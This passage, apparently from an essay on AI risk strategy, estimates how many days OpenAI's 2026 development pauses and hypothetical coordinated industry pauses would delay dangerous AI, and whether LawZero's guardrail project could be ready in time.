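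These figures also assume that a day lost at OpenAI is a day gained for the world. Suppose OpenAI would have built the first dangerous system, g days ahead of its closest rival, and that pauses delay it by d days. If the rival does not pause, the first dangerous system arrives later by only

min(d, g) days.

With a lead of ten days, a 25-day pause gains ten. If the rival was ahead to begin with, the pause gains nothing.

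For anyone worried mainly about misuse, the gain may be even smaller. Developers of open models kept working while OpenAI paused. If they do not rely on copying OpenAI's newest models, dangerous AI becomes widespread on the same date as before, and each day the leaders postpone F shortens the lag by a day.

The pauses also came before the AI helpers that the guaranteed-safe project is waiting for, so they did little for it. LawZero can make better use of an early pause because its engineers do not have to wait for a superhuman AI researcher.

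Regular short pauses would gain more time if every developer near the frontier, including those in China, adopted them. If they all paused for 25 days in each quarter of 2027, as OpenAI did between July and the start of October 2026, dangerous AI would arrive and spread about 100 days later. If LawZero's engineering took two years and deployment six months, its guardrail would still be almost three months late with a three-month lag and about three weeks late with a five-month lag, but it would be ready in time with a seven-month lag.
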